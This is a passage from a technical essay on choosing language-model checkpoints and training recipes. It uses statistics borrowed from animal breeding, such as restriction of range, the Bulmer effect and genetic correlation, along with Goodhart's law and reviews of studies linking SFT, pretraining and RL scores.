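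Using more validation questions improved checkpoint selection, and selecting by accuracy worked better than selecting by loss. But neither accuracy nor agreement clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation questions. The interval for accuracy includes average gains of up to about a third of a point. Selecting by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 configurations and did worse in the other 10.

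Chang and colleagues then set their procedure in advance and trained 12 new models on commonsense reasoning. Choosing checkpoints by accuracy on 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points. With the larger set, choosing by accuracy beat choosing by validation loss by 1.05 points, but it beat the last checkpoint by only 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Even with three times as many validation questions, the advantage over the last checkpoint remained too small to establish.

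Another of their tests shows how misleading the apparent gains can be. They split each set of test questions in half 200 times, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other, even though each half had between 250 and 2,000 questions.

The last checkpoint was hard to beat partly because it was already good. On the full test set, the top scorer was only 0.97 points ahead of it on average, and some of that gap is luck. The learning rate also fell steadily towards the end of the runs, which may have favoured the last checkpoint. Checkpoint selection could help more in longer runs or runs that overfit badly.

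None of these checkpoints went on to RL, so the experiment concerns the early score, not final behaviour. It suggests that picking the top-scoring checkpoint from one run adds very little true early ability for later training to build on. The choice of checkpoint could still matter after RL, but the early score wouldn't help the team choose.

### What selection does to the survivors

Suppose a team scores many varied checkpoints and trains only the top 10% further. The survivors' early scores all lie above the cut-off, mostly close to it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, their variance shrinks by the fraction

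k = i(i − x)

where x is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average, and i is the selection intensity. For the top 10%, x is 1.28 and i is 1.755, so k is 0.83 and the survivors have only 17% of the original variance. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, give 0.7 to 0.9 as the usual range in breeding.

Now suppose the correlation between the measured early score and the final value is 0.6 in the whole group. The early score then accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in final values, and other differences account for 64%. If the total variance is 100, selection cuts the early score's part from 36 to about 6 and leaves the other 64 unchanged. Within the selected group, the early score therefore accounts for about 6 parts in 70, or 8.7%, and the correlation is √0.087, or 0.29.

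| Share kept | Selection intensity | k | Correlation among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Statisticians call this restriction of range, and they can correct for it if they know how varied the scores were before selection. By the time a team has trained its chosen checkpoints to the end, it has already used its early test to drop most of the candidates that the test could identify as weak. If the team then judges the test only on the remaining checkpoints, without making the correction, it may wrongly decide that the test is nearly useless.

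The survivors' final values still have 70% of their original variance, so a team that carries several survivors forward will still have real differences to choose between. Ranking them by the early score again would add little, because almost all of the remaining variance comes from differences that score doesn't capture.

Selection can create a trade-off between traits that were unrelated in the whole group. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* gives a minimal example with two genes, each with a good and a bad version. All four combinations start out equally common. Selection makes the combination with two good versions more common and the one with none less common, while those with one of each stay as they were. Afterwards, individuals with the good version of one gene are slightly less likely to have the good version of the other than individuals with the bad version of the first gene.

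The same thing happens if a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score and keeps the checkpoints with the highest totals. A checkpoint that is weak on one trait is kept only if it is very strong on the other. Among the checkpoints kept, the more helpful ones will therefore tend to be less safe, even if the two traits were unrelated before selection. Anyone who studied only those checkpoints could mistake this pattern for a real conflict between helpfulness and safety.

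### Selecting on the same score over many generations

In a breeding population, these negative associations reduce the variation available for further selection. Breeders call this the Bulmer effect. Van Grevenhof and colleagues work it out for genomic selection, in which breeders estimate an animal's value from its genetic markers. Selection shrinks the variance of these estimates among the parents by the fraction k. Half of what remains passes to the next generation as differences between families, and the reshuffling of genes within families adds back half of the original variance:

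next variance = ½ × (1 − k) × current variance + ½ × original variance

After a few generations the variance settles at its original value divided by 1 + k. Progress per generation is proportional to the standard deviation, so it falls by a factor of √(1 + k). If breeders keep the top 5%, k is 0.86 and they lose 27% of their initial rate of progress. In the same example, the correlation between estimated and true values falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

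The loss is smaller when breeders select on an animal's own measured performance. It is 7% at a heritability of 0.10 and 21% at 0.50. Van Grevenhof and colleagues explain that genomic selection acts only on the genetic variation that the markers capture, and does so with full accuracy, so it uses up that variation faster.

Most of this is theory and simulation, but there is some direct evidence. In *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) estimate that genetic variance among female Manech Tête Rousse dairy sheep fell by about 13%. They attribute 10 percentage points of the loss to the Bulmer effect and 3 to drift, the random loss of variation in a limited population. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* mentions fruit-fly experiments from the 1970s in which researchers suppressed much of the reshuffling of genes, and long-term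 progress slowed.

A developer does something similar when each new model starts from the data mixes and settings that scored best last time. Recipes don't reshuffle automatically as genes do, so the lost variation returns only if the team tries new ingredients. If a test has a reliability of 0.5 and a team keeps the top 10% of its recipes, selection removes 0.83 × 0.5, or about 42%, of the true variance. On a new test with the same amount of noise, the survivors' scores have a reliability of only 0.37, so a second round of selection achieves less than the first. Aligned behaviour unrelated to the score keeps all of its variation and does not improve. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, and the new methods that teams invent between generations may outweigh the effect.

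Reusing the same test questions also lets the luck of one round's winner carry over into the next. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their instructions for up to 20 generations and tested each version on the same set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. The larger set also led to better instructions on a question-classification task, but made no clear difference on school mathematics.

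A candidate that wins by luck can also be hard to replace, since later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang's results fit this explanation, although they didn't isolate the cause. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not improve the final results. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 unseen questions removed the average bias but left a typical error of about 6 points in each estimate. These experiments changed instructions, not weights, so the effects may differ in size for checkpoints.

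### Goodhart's law by noise and at the extremes

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms behind this. In one of them, *regressional* Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus noise. An example is the winner's curse, in which the top scorer is worse than its score suggests, though choosing it is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes"). In practice, using Bayes means shrinking the scores.

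In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between score and goal changes at high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Shrinking doesn't help, because it assumes that the relationship in the middle of the range still holds at the top. A longer test doesn't help either, because it would only identify the most extreme candidate more reliably. The tool-use model that collapsed in RL after 16 passes of SFT may be an example, if the extra passes took it outside the range in which higher accuracy meant a better starting point.

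The direction of the relationship between score and true value helps to tell the two apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if the true values and the noise are both normal and independent, the expected true value always rises with the score. In its experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the proxy kept rising, so something other than normal noise had to be involved. Likewise, if the checkpoints with the highest early scores repeatedly finish below the middling ones, normal noise in the early test cannot fully explain the result.

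Manheim and Garrabrant's *causal* and *adversarial* kinds of Goodhart effect arise when someone acts on the score or responds to it, rather than only selecting by it. In a causal case, a developer adds practice questions in the test's format, which can raise the score without improving the underlying ability. In an adversarial case, an SFT team tunes its model to the benchmark that managers use to judge it, at the expense of the final model.

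Noise can also do much more damage if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. When a score is the sum of true ability and normal noise, a very high score usually means that both were fairly high. But with heavy-tailed noise, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error, so it provides almost no information about ability.

Suppose checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the test is exact, except that each checkpoint has a 1% chance of getting 20 extra points because test answers leaked into its training data. With ten candidates, the top scorer's true score is on average 2.8 points above the group average. With a hundred candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the error, and the top scorer's average true advantage falls to 2.2 points while its measured advantage more than triples.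 If the noise were normally distributed instead, adding candidates would have improved the choice.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about keeping only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the remaining candidates falls back to that of the whole group as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that with long-tailed errors, optimising the measure can even reduce true value.

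Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score individual answers during RL, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about reward models, but benchmark errors may still have heavy tails, because a leak or a grading bug can lift one checkpoint far above the rest. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to remove. If one checkpoint has an unusually large lead, a team has reason to read its answers and retest it on new questions before starting an RL run from it.

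## Estimating the correlation between stages

The formula for expected gain needs the correlation between candidates' true values at the two stages. A team has only measured scores, and the correlation between those is a different number. Breeders relate the two as follows:

observed correlation = hX·hY·rG + eX·eY·rE

Here rG is the genetic correlation (the rA of the gain formula), h² is the heritability of each trait, and e² is the remaining share of its variance, 1 − h². rE is the correlation between the non-genetic influences on the two traits. For models, h² becomes the reliability of each score, and rE becomes the correlation between the luck in the early score and the luck in the final one.

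If the errors at the two stages are uncorrelated, rE is zero and the observed correlation is smaller than the true one. A true correlation of 0.8 looks like 0.4 when both scores have a reliability of 0.5. A team that saw 0.4 would not know whether its tests were noisy or RL really reorders the checkpoints. More questions and seeds would fix only the noise.

Shared luck pushes the observed correlation up. If the early and final tests use the same questions, a checkpoint that happens to suit those questions will do well on both. With reliabilities of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 between the luck in the early and final scores, the team would see a correlation of 0.3 even if the true values were unrelated. The observed correlation can even have the wrong sign. With heritabilities of 0.3, a genetic correlation of −0.4 and an environmental correlation (rE) of +0.5, it is 0.3 × (−0.4) + 0.7 × 0.5,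 or +0.23.

### How breeders isolate the genetic part

Breeders use relatives. A bull's daughters by different cows are half-sisters. If they live on separate farms, his genes are the main thing they have in common, so a resemblance between one daughter's weight and another daughter's feed intake points to genes that affect both traits. The covariance between trait X in one half-sister and trait Y in another is a quarter of the genetic covariance, covG. Between a parent's X and its offspring's Y, it is half. Resemblance in a single trait gives the genetic variances in the same way, and then

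rG = covG / (σGX·σGY)

where σGX and σGY are the genetic standard deviations. Suppose the covariance between half-sisters is 9 for weight, 4 for feed intake, and 3 between one sister's weight and the other's feed intake. Each figure is a quarter of the genetic quantity, so the quarters cancel and rG is 3/√(9 × 4), or 0.5.

Herds rarely divide into neat families, so breeders now usually fit a multivariate mixed model. It treats each record as the sum of a herd average, the animal's genetic value and a remainder, for both traits at once, and uses the pedigree to determine how closely the genetic values of any two animals should resemble each other. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) then finds the variances and covariances that make the data most probable. It is called "restricted" because it corrects for estimating the herd averages from the same data, which would otherwise make the variance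 estimates too small. The method uses records from distant as well as close relatives, and from animals with a record for only one trait.

### Why the estimates are so imprecise

An estimate of rG is a ratio of three quantities that are themselves hard to estimate. In 1959 the geneticist Alan Robertson worked out an approximate standard error, which textbooks give in this simplified form:

SE(rG) ≈ (1 − rG²)/√2 × √[SE(h²X)·SE(h²Y) / (h²X·h²Y)]

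If both heritabilities are 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, and rG is 0.5, the standard error of rG is about 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.85.

The formula gives a standard error of zero when rG is 1, however poor the data. Bijma and Bastiaansen (2014), in *Standard error of the genetic correlation*, show that this is very inaccurate unless the families' genetic values have reliabilities close to 1. For traits measured on different animals from N half-sib families, they derive

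SE(rG)² ≈ [1/(RX·RY) + (1 + 0.5/RX² + 0.5/RY² − 2/RX − 2/RY)·rG² + rG⁴] / (N − 1)

where RX and RY are those reliabilities. Across 320 simulated breeding schemes, its predictions were off by 3.2% on average. With perfect reliabilities it reduces to (1 − rG²)/√(N − 1), the usual standard error of a correlation.

Bijma and Bastiaansen study this problem for breeders who select purebred animals to improve crossbred ones. Selecting on purebred records loses about 10% of the possible progress if the genetic correlation is 0.9, and about 30% if it is 0.7. Telling those two values apart requires a standard error of about 0.05, and most schemes would need more than 100 families even to get a useful estimate. With 100 sires, 40 offspring per sire for each trait, and heritabilities of 0.1, the standard error is still about 0.2 when the true correlation is 0.4.

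Estimated correlations can also fall outside the possible range of −1 to 1. *Genetic links between post-reproductive lifespan and family size in Framingham* reports some genetic correlations below −1, which can happen when REML estimates a variance as negative.

### Cheverud's conjecture

In 1988 James Cheverud proposed using observed correlations in place of genetic ones when data are scarce. He compared 41 published pairs of correlation tables and found only broad agreement overall, but close agreement in the studies with the largest samples. He concluded that much of the disagreement came from poor estimates of the genetic correlations. He also suggested that the two should agree because genes and environment tend to affect growth in similar ways.

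*Can One Predict the Evolution of Quantitative Characters Without Genetics?* (Willis, Coyne and Kirkpatrick, 1991) is the most notable criticism of the conjecture. Later researchers adopted its measure of disagreement, the average absolute gap between the genetic and observed correlations. *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations* (Sodini, Kemper and colleagues, 2018) reviews the replies that followed. Roff found average gaps of 0.24 to 0.46 in 1996, but thought that sampling error in the genetic estimates could account for them. Hadfield and colleagues argued in 2007 that the conjecture can't hold for every trait, because some environmental effects oppose the genetic ones. For animal behaviour, Dochtermann found in 2011 that observed correlations reliably had the same sign as the genetic ones but differed from them in size by 0.27 on average.

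Sodini and colleagues then tested the conjecture in humans. They split 108,035 participants in the UK Biobank into two halves and compared genetic correlations from one half with observed correlations from the other. Over 136 pairs of traits, the average gap was 0.06 and the largest was 0.24. These results strongly support the conjecture, although the study excluded traits with very low heritability. *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity*, a study of Japanese participants, found that for each of its three low-heritability traits, the genetic and observed correlations with at least one other trait differed by more than 0.3. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* adds that environmental effects can hide a negative genetic correlation where one trait improves at the expense of another.

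Cheverud's biological reason doesn't apply to checkpoints. Good feeding and good genes both make an animal grow, but lucky guesses on a benchmark have no similar connection with the effects of training. The observed correlation between checkpoint scores will usually be too small if the tests use separate questions, and it may be too large if they share them. His statistical reason still applies, because with few candidates the observed correlation, though biased, is stable and can be closer to the truth than a corrected one that varies widely, so it makes sense to report both.

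### A design with recipes and seeds

To adapt the half-sister design to models, a team can treat recipes as the bulls and training runs with different seeds as their daughters. The team draws recipes at random from those it would seriously consider, trains each through all the stages with at least two seeds, and scores every run after SFT and again after RL.

Random variation is independent between two runs of the same recipe, so the covariance across recipes between one run's early score and the other's final score estimates the covariance of the recipes' true early and final values. Similarly, the covariance between the two runs' early scores estimates the variance of true early values, and the covariance between their final scores estimates the variance of true final values. Putting these three estimates into the formula for rG gives the between-stage correlation.

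Early and final scores from the same run have a higher covariance if some of the run's random variation persists in the weights. A team should include this extra covariance if it plans to continue from the saved checkpoint, but leave it out if it plans to rerun the winning recipe with a new seed. A team continuing from the checkpoint also needs to know how much of the variation in final scores comes from randomness in the RL stage itself. It can estimate this by starting two RL runs from the same checkpoint.

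Each measurement needs its own test questions, and all rewordings of a question should go to the same measurement. Chang and colleagues did this when they separated validation questions from training data. Apart from the recipe itself, runs of one recipe should not share anything that could affect their scores, such as a version of the grading program that the other recipes didn't use. Breeders have the same problem with littermates. Tilapia breeders commonly mate each male to only two females, and the offspring of one female share their early conditions. Bijma and Bastiaansen calculate that estimates from such schemes remain very imprecise even with 600 families.

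To measure uncertainty, Chang and colleagues resampled their configurations 20,000 times, keeping all seeds of a configuration together. Resampling individual runs would treat three seeds of one configuration as three separate configurations and make the interval too narrow.

### Correcting an observed correlation

Suppose a team trains 20 recipes with three seeds each and averages the scores of each recipe.

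| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the recipe averages | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Variance between seeds of one recipe | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Noise in an average of three seeds | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| True variance between recipes | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Reliability of a recipe average | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The noise in an average is the variance between seeds divided by three, and subtracting it from the variance of the averages leaves the true variance. If the observed correlation between early and final averages is 0.42, the corrected value is

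0.42 / √(0.70 × 0.50) = 0.42 / 0.59 ≈ 0.71

This assumes luck at the two stages is independent. Suppose instead that some luck persists, giving early and final scores a covariance of 0.9 among the seeds of one recipe. This luck then contributes a third of that, 0.3, to the covariance of the averages. The total covariance of the averages is 0.42 × √(5.0 × 4.0), or 1.88, so the recipes contribute the other 1.58. Dividing 1.58 by √(3.5 × 2.0) gives a correlation of 0.60 for a team that will rerun the recipe.

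Correcting the estimate also widens its confidence interval. With 20 recipes, the 95% interval around 0.42 runs from −0.03 to 0.73. Dividing both ends by 0.59 gives −0.05 to 1.23, so 60 complete training runs would rule out neither a correlation of zero nor a perfect one. Even this interval treats the reliabilities as exact, when the team has only estimated them.

The correction is of little use when final values barely differ. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of a school mathematics dataset, all but one containing deliberate errors, and then ran the same RL on each resulting model. After SFT, the worst model was 43.57 points less accurate than the one trained on error-free data. After RL, it was 1.83 points behind. Accuracy after SFT was almost uncorrelated with accuracy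 after RL.

With 361 versions, an observed correlation of −0.06 has an interval from about −0.16 to +0.05. A true correlation of 0.5 could produce a value in that range only if real differences between versions accounted for less than about 1% of the variance in final scores. A single RL run per version is not enough to check this. Either way, the final scores were so close that choosing well would have gained little.

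### Candidates that never get a final score

Most teams run RL only on the checkpoints that scored best, so they have no final scores for the rest. This restriction of range makes the correlation between early and final scores smaller among the chosen checkpoints than in the whole group. If the relationship is linear, however, choosing checkpoints by their early scores does not change the slope of the regression line. The team can then work out the correlation for the whole group from the slope, the scatter around the line and the spread of all the early scores.

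Estimating the slope from only the top-scoring checkpoints makes it less precise. The standard deviation of early scores among the top 10% of candidates is only 41% of that among all candidates, so the slope's standard error is about 2.4 times as large as it would be with the same number of candidates chosen at random. We also can't tell from the chosen checkpoints whether the relationship stays linear at lower scores.

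REML can also correct for the selection if the data include every candidate's early scores and the team chose on those scores alone. An extra criterion, such as the informal "vibe-test" questions that the Olmo 3 team asked its shortlisted models, would break the second condition. Running RL on a few of the rejected checkpoints, chosen at random, is a more dependable remedy.

### Within one run and across recipes

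The correlation across recipes can have the opposite sign from the correlation among checkpoints of a single run. Suppose three recipes have average early scores of 40, 50 and 60 and average final scores, measured after RL, of 60, 70 and 80. Within each run, a later checkpoint has an early score two points higher and a final score two points lower. A team should then choose the recipe with the highest early score, but the checkpoint with the lower early score within that recipe's run. Pooling all the checkpoints would give a correlation of almost +1, and a team that relied on it would choose the wrong checkpoint.

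This can happen because the differences between recipes aren't the same as the differences between checkpoints. Better data can raise both the early and the final score, while extra passes over the same data can raise the early score and leave less for RL to improve. Kang and colleagues found evidence of both patterns. Across versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with different amounts of data, passes and learning rates, the early score explained 43% of the variance in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. When they trained a Qwen3 model for more passes on the same data, its SFT scores were far above the base model's, but its score after RL fell. The two results come from different base models and datasets, which may explain part of the contrast.

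Pooling different base models can be just as misleading. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, report a rank correlation of −0.75 between accuracy after SFT and the best pass@10 during RL for a Qwen coding model. Pooling their averages for that model with those for a stronger DeepSeek model gives a correlation of about +0.73, simply because the DeepSeek model scores higher at both stages. Aphale and Liu warn against comparing levels across the two models.

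The correlation within a run isn't always negative. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), RL did better from later SFT checkpoints, reaching 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% from those after one, two and three passes. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) found that intermediate checkpoints, after 8 to 10 passes, gave the best results. The checkpoint after 12 passes had the best score before RL, but RL hardly improved it. When the best starting point is in the middle, the correlation can be close to zero even though the choice of checkpoint matters.

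*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports results for three SFT recipes that ranked in the same order on pass@64 before RL and at their peaks during it. They scored 23.0%, 25.6% and 35.2% before RL, and peaked at 26.8%, 28.6% and 36.4%. The weakest recipe gained the most, but not enough to overtake the others. Each recipe had only one RL run, so this is weak evidence about recipes in general.

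A team should estimate the correlation separately for each kind of choice it makes. A mixed model can do this by estimating separate variances and covariances for recipes and for checkpoints within a run.

### How many full runs it takes

A standard way to put an interval around a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points. The correlation of −0.75 from Aphale and Liu rests on 15 points. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from −0.91 to −0.39. But the points are five depths of SFT, each with three seeds. If the seeds at each depth were exact repeats, there would be only five independent points, and the interval would run from −0.98 to +0.39. The right interval lies somewhere between these extremes.

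Now suppose a team wants to know whether its between-stage correlation is 0.3 or 0.8. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, choosing early gains about 1.0 point at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.6 points at 0.8, compared with 4.1 for running RL on all ten. To have an 80% chance of rejecting 0.3 at the usual 5% level when the truth is 0.8, the team needs

n = 3 + [2.80 / (difference in z)]²

recipes. Noise brings the two observed correlations closer together and raises the number quickly:

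| Reliability, early and final | How 0.3 and 0.8 would appear | Recipes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.30 and 0.80 | 16 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.24 and 0.64 | 33 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.18 and 0.47 | 73 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.40 | 109 |

These figures assume that the reliabilities are known. A team that trains each recipe only once can't estimate them, but using two seeds per recipe barely changes the total number of runs needed for the same precision. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5 at both stages, the team needs 109 recipes with one seed each (109 full runs), 55 with two seeds (110 runs) or 40 with three (120 runs). Improving the early score reduces the total and takes less compute than extra full runs. If longer tests and extra SFT runs raise its reliability to 0.9, the team needs 36 recipes with two full runs each, or 72 runs.

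That is still far too many runs for a large model. At the Olmo 3 team's quoted price, 72 runs as long as its extended RL run would cost about $16 million.

### What small runs can replace

Small models make it practical to train this many pipelines. Misra and colleagues estimate 1.92 GPU-hours for each SFT run and 2.85 for each RL run, so all 361 versions took about 1,700 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of the compute used for that single Olmo 3 run. A team can use many small pipelines to estimate how much scores vary between seeds, test its analysis, and identify types of recipe whose early scores look suspiciously good.

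Small runs can't be used to estimate the correlation for the large model, because models respond differently to the same training. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of SFT examples, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model improved both after SFT and after RL. Qwen3 models improved substantially after SFT but finished RL at about the same level as they had with fewer examples.

In Falconer's terms, final behaviour at small scale and final behaviour at full scale are two traits with their own correlation. Suppose the early score correlates at 0.8 with the small-scale result, which correlates at 0.6 with the full-scale result. The correlation between the early score and the full-scale result could then be anything from 0 to 0.96. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.48, which is correct only if the early score adds no information about the full-scale result beyond what the small-scale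 result provides.

A team can narrow the range only by training some of the same recipes at full size. A handful of full runs is too few to measure the correlation well, but it can be enough to show that the small-scale estimate doesn't hold at full size. If the estimated correlation is 0.8 in small runs and −0.6 in six full runs with reliable scores, the gap is about 3.1 standard errors, and the team should stop relying on the small-scale figure.

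## How well early capability scores predict later ones

Several research groups have taken enough models through two or more training stages to show how early scores relate to later ones. Most of these models have 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests cover mathematics or question answering. Early scores predict the final ranking almost perfectly in some comparisons and worse than chance in others.

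### Perplexity and fine-tuning

The standard score during pretraining is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity works well for comparing models of different sizes, since larger models tend to have lower perplexity and also do better after fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it also works for models of the same size.

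Zeng and colleagues continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways, varying the data mix, the filtering, and the training objective. Some variants learned to predict the next token, some to fill in missing stretches of text, and some to do both. The team then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of variants, they checked whether the one with the better early score also did better after fine-tuning. In the table, "few-shot" accuracy means accuracy before fine-tuning, with one or five solved examples in the prompt.

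| Early score | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, predicting the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity, filling in missing text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot, commonsense reasoning | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot, questions with documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot, questions from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

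If both scores follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their correlation. The 33% for ordinary perplexity therefore corresponds to a correlation of about −0.50, so choosing among these variants by perplexity would have been worse than choosing at random. The 77% in the fourth row corresponds to a correlation of about +0.74.

Differences in training objective are a likely reason for the reversal. Perplexity partly measures how closely a variant's training matched next-token prediction, so it favours variants trained only on that task. Earlier research, however, had found that training a model to fill in missing text helps fine-tuning. A team that uses the same objective for all its candidates may not see a reversal like this.

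Few-shot accuracy on questions that came with documents predicted commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning better than few-shot commonsense accuracy did, so the best early predictor of a skill was not always an early test of that same skill.

Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine all five scores, using pairs from 30 of the variants, and tested it on pairs from the other 20. It ordered 73% to 75% of the test pairs correctly. Its accuracy was near 50% for the fifth of pairs that differed least in final performance and about 90% for the fifth that differed most, so most of its mistakes would have mattered little. Finding the single best variant was harder, and a team would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight to be sure of including it.

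### Comparing base models of very different sizes

A developer that doesn't pretrain its own model faces a similar choice among other companies' base models, which have had no post-training. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared base models ranging from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions where each answer is graded against a detailed checklist.

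Base models are poor at writing answers to open-ended questions, so Li and colleagues tested whether they could recognise good ones. For each question, a stronger model wrote two answers of similar length, one that met every item on a checklist and one made to fail between one and five of them. The checklist covered qualities such as factual accuracy, completeness, format and safety. A second model checked both answers. The base model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the better answer. The full test has 28,683 pairs covering medicine, law, finance, instruction following and creative writing.

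These scores had correlations above 0.90 with the later performance of the instruction-tuned versions, including 0.91 for instruction following. A correlation this high is easier to get when the candidates range in size from very small to very large. If a developer's own candidates had only a third of that spread in early scores, and the scatter around the trend line stayed the same, the 0.91 correlation would drop to about 0.59. But size can't be the whole explanation, because knowledge scores also tend to rise with size and they predicted HealthBench results poorly.

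The test is less convincing for weak models. Two of the 16 models in the main results averaged 41% and 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores may partly reflect trouble with the two-choice format.

Li and colleagues also trained three of the models for 200 steps with RL on medical questions. The models' final ranking matched the test's prediction, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ahead of an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This is encouraging, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess would have been right one time in six.

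An early test must also be difficult enough to separate the candidates. When Li and colleagues made the worse answers by rewriting one passage of a good answer, the 30- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models scored 79.2% and 80.6%. The rewriting left obvious breaks in the text that both models could detect. With the more careful method of making worse answers, the models' scores on medical questions differed by about 10 points.

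### Longer and unfinished pretraining

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch, through pretraining, continued pretraining on mathematics, SFT and RL. Their early score was average accuracy on multiple-choice tests of general language and common sense. Their later scores were accuracy on mathematics problems and other kinds of reasoning.

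As pretraining increased from 20 to 80 billion tokens, the early score of the one-billion-parameter models rose from about 46% to 52%, and their accuracy in mathematics after SFT, taking the most common of 16 answers, rose from 8% to 15%. Quadrupling the pretraining again, to 320 billion tokens, raised that accuracy only to 17%. Beyond 160 billion tokens, several measures of reasoning outside mathematics got worse after post-training, which the early score did not predict.

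*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of decline "catastrophic overtraining". As Qi and colleagues describe that work, very long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so it forgets more during fine-tuning. A team that keeps pretraining as long as the early score rises could therefore go past the best point for fine-tuning.

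Continued pretraining on mathematics clearly reversed the models' ranking between the early general score and the mathematics score after SFT. The more mathematics a model was trained on at this stage, the lower its general score fell. But after SFT, a model trained on 50 billion tokens of mathematical text solved 19.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 6.0% for a model that skipped the stage. Replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text slowed the loss of general ability and raised the result to 21.0%. A team that selected on the general score alone would have skipped the stage that helped most. Adding an early mathematics test could prevent this mistake.

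Another reversal would be harder to notice. Qi and colleagues compared models from complete short pretraining runs with intermediate checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run, matched by number of training tokens. They gave every model the same SFT and tested it on the easiest problems in the MATH benchmark.

| Checkpoint | Early score | Pass@16 after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
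| 20 billion tokens, partway through | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion tokens, complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion tokens, partway through | 49.1% | 9.4% |

The intermediate checkpoint at 40 billion tokens had an early score 2.6 points higher than the model from a complete 20-billion-token run, but after SFT its pass@16 was about half as high. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate, which falls steadily over a complete run and was still high at the intermediate checkpoints.

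Yano and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that pretraining without lowering the learning rate improves the results of SFT. The EvoLM models were also very weak at this point, solving only 1% to 3% of these problems with a single answer, so the explanation is uncertain. Still, both studies give a team reason not to rely on early scores when its candidates are at different points in their learning-rate schedules.

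### From SFT to RL

The most detailed evidence on the step from SFT to RL comes from Kang and colleagues, who used more than a million GPU-hours, about nine times as many as the extended Olmo 3 run. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, a Mistral model with 12 billion and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion on solutions to mathematics problems from public datasets. They varied the number and kind of examples and how many times each model was trained on them. Then they ran RL on problems with checkable answers.

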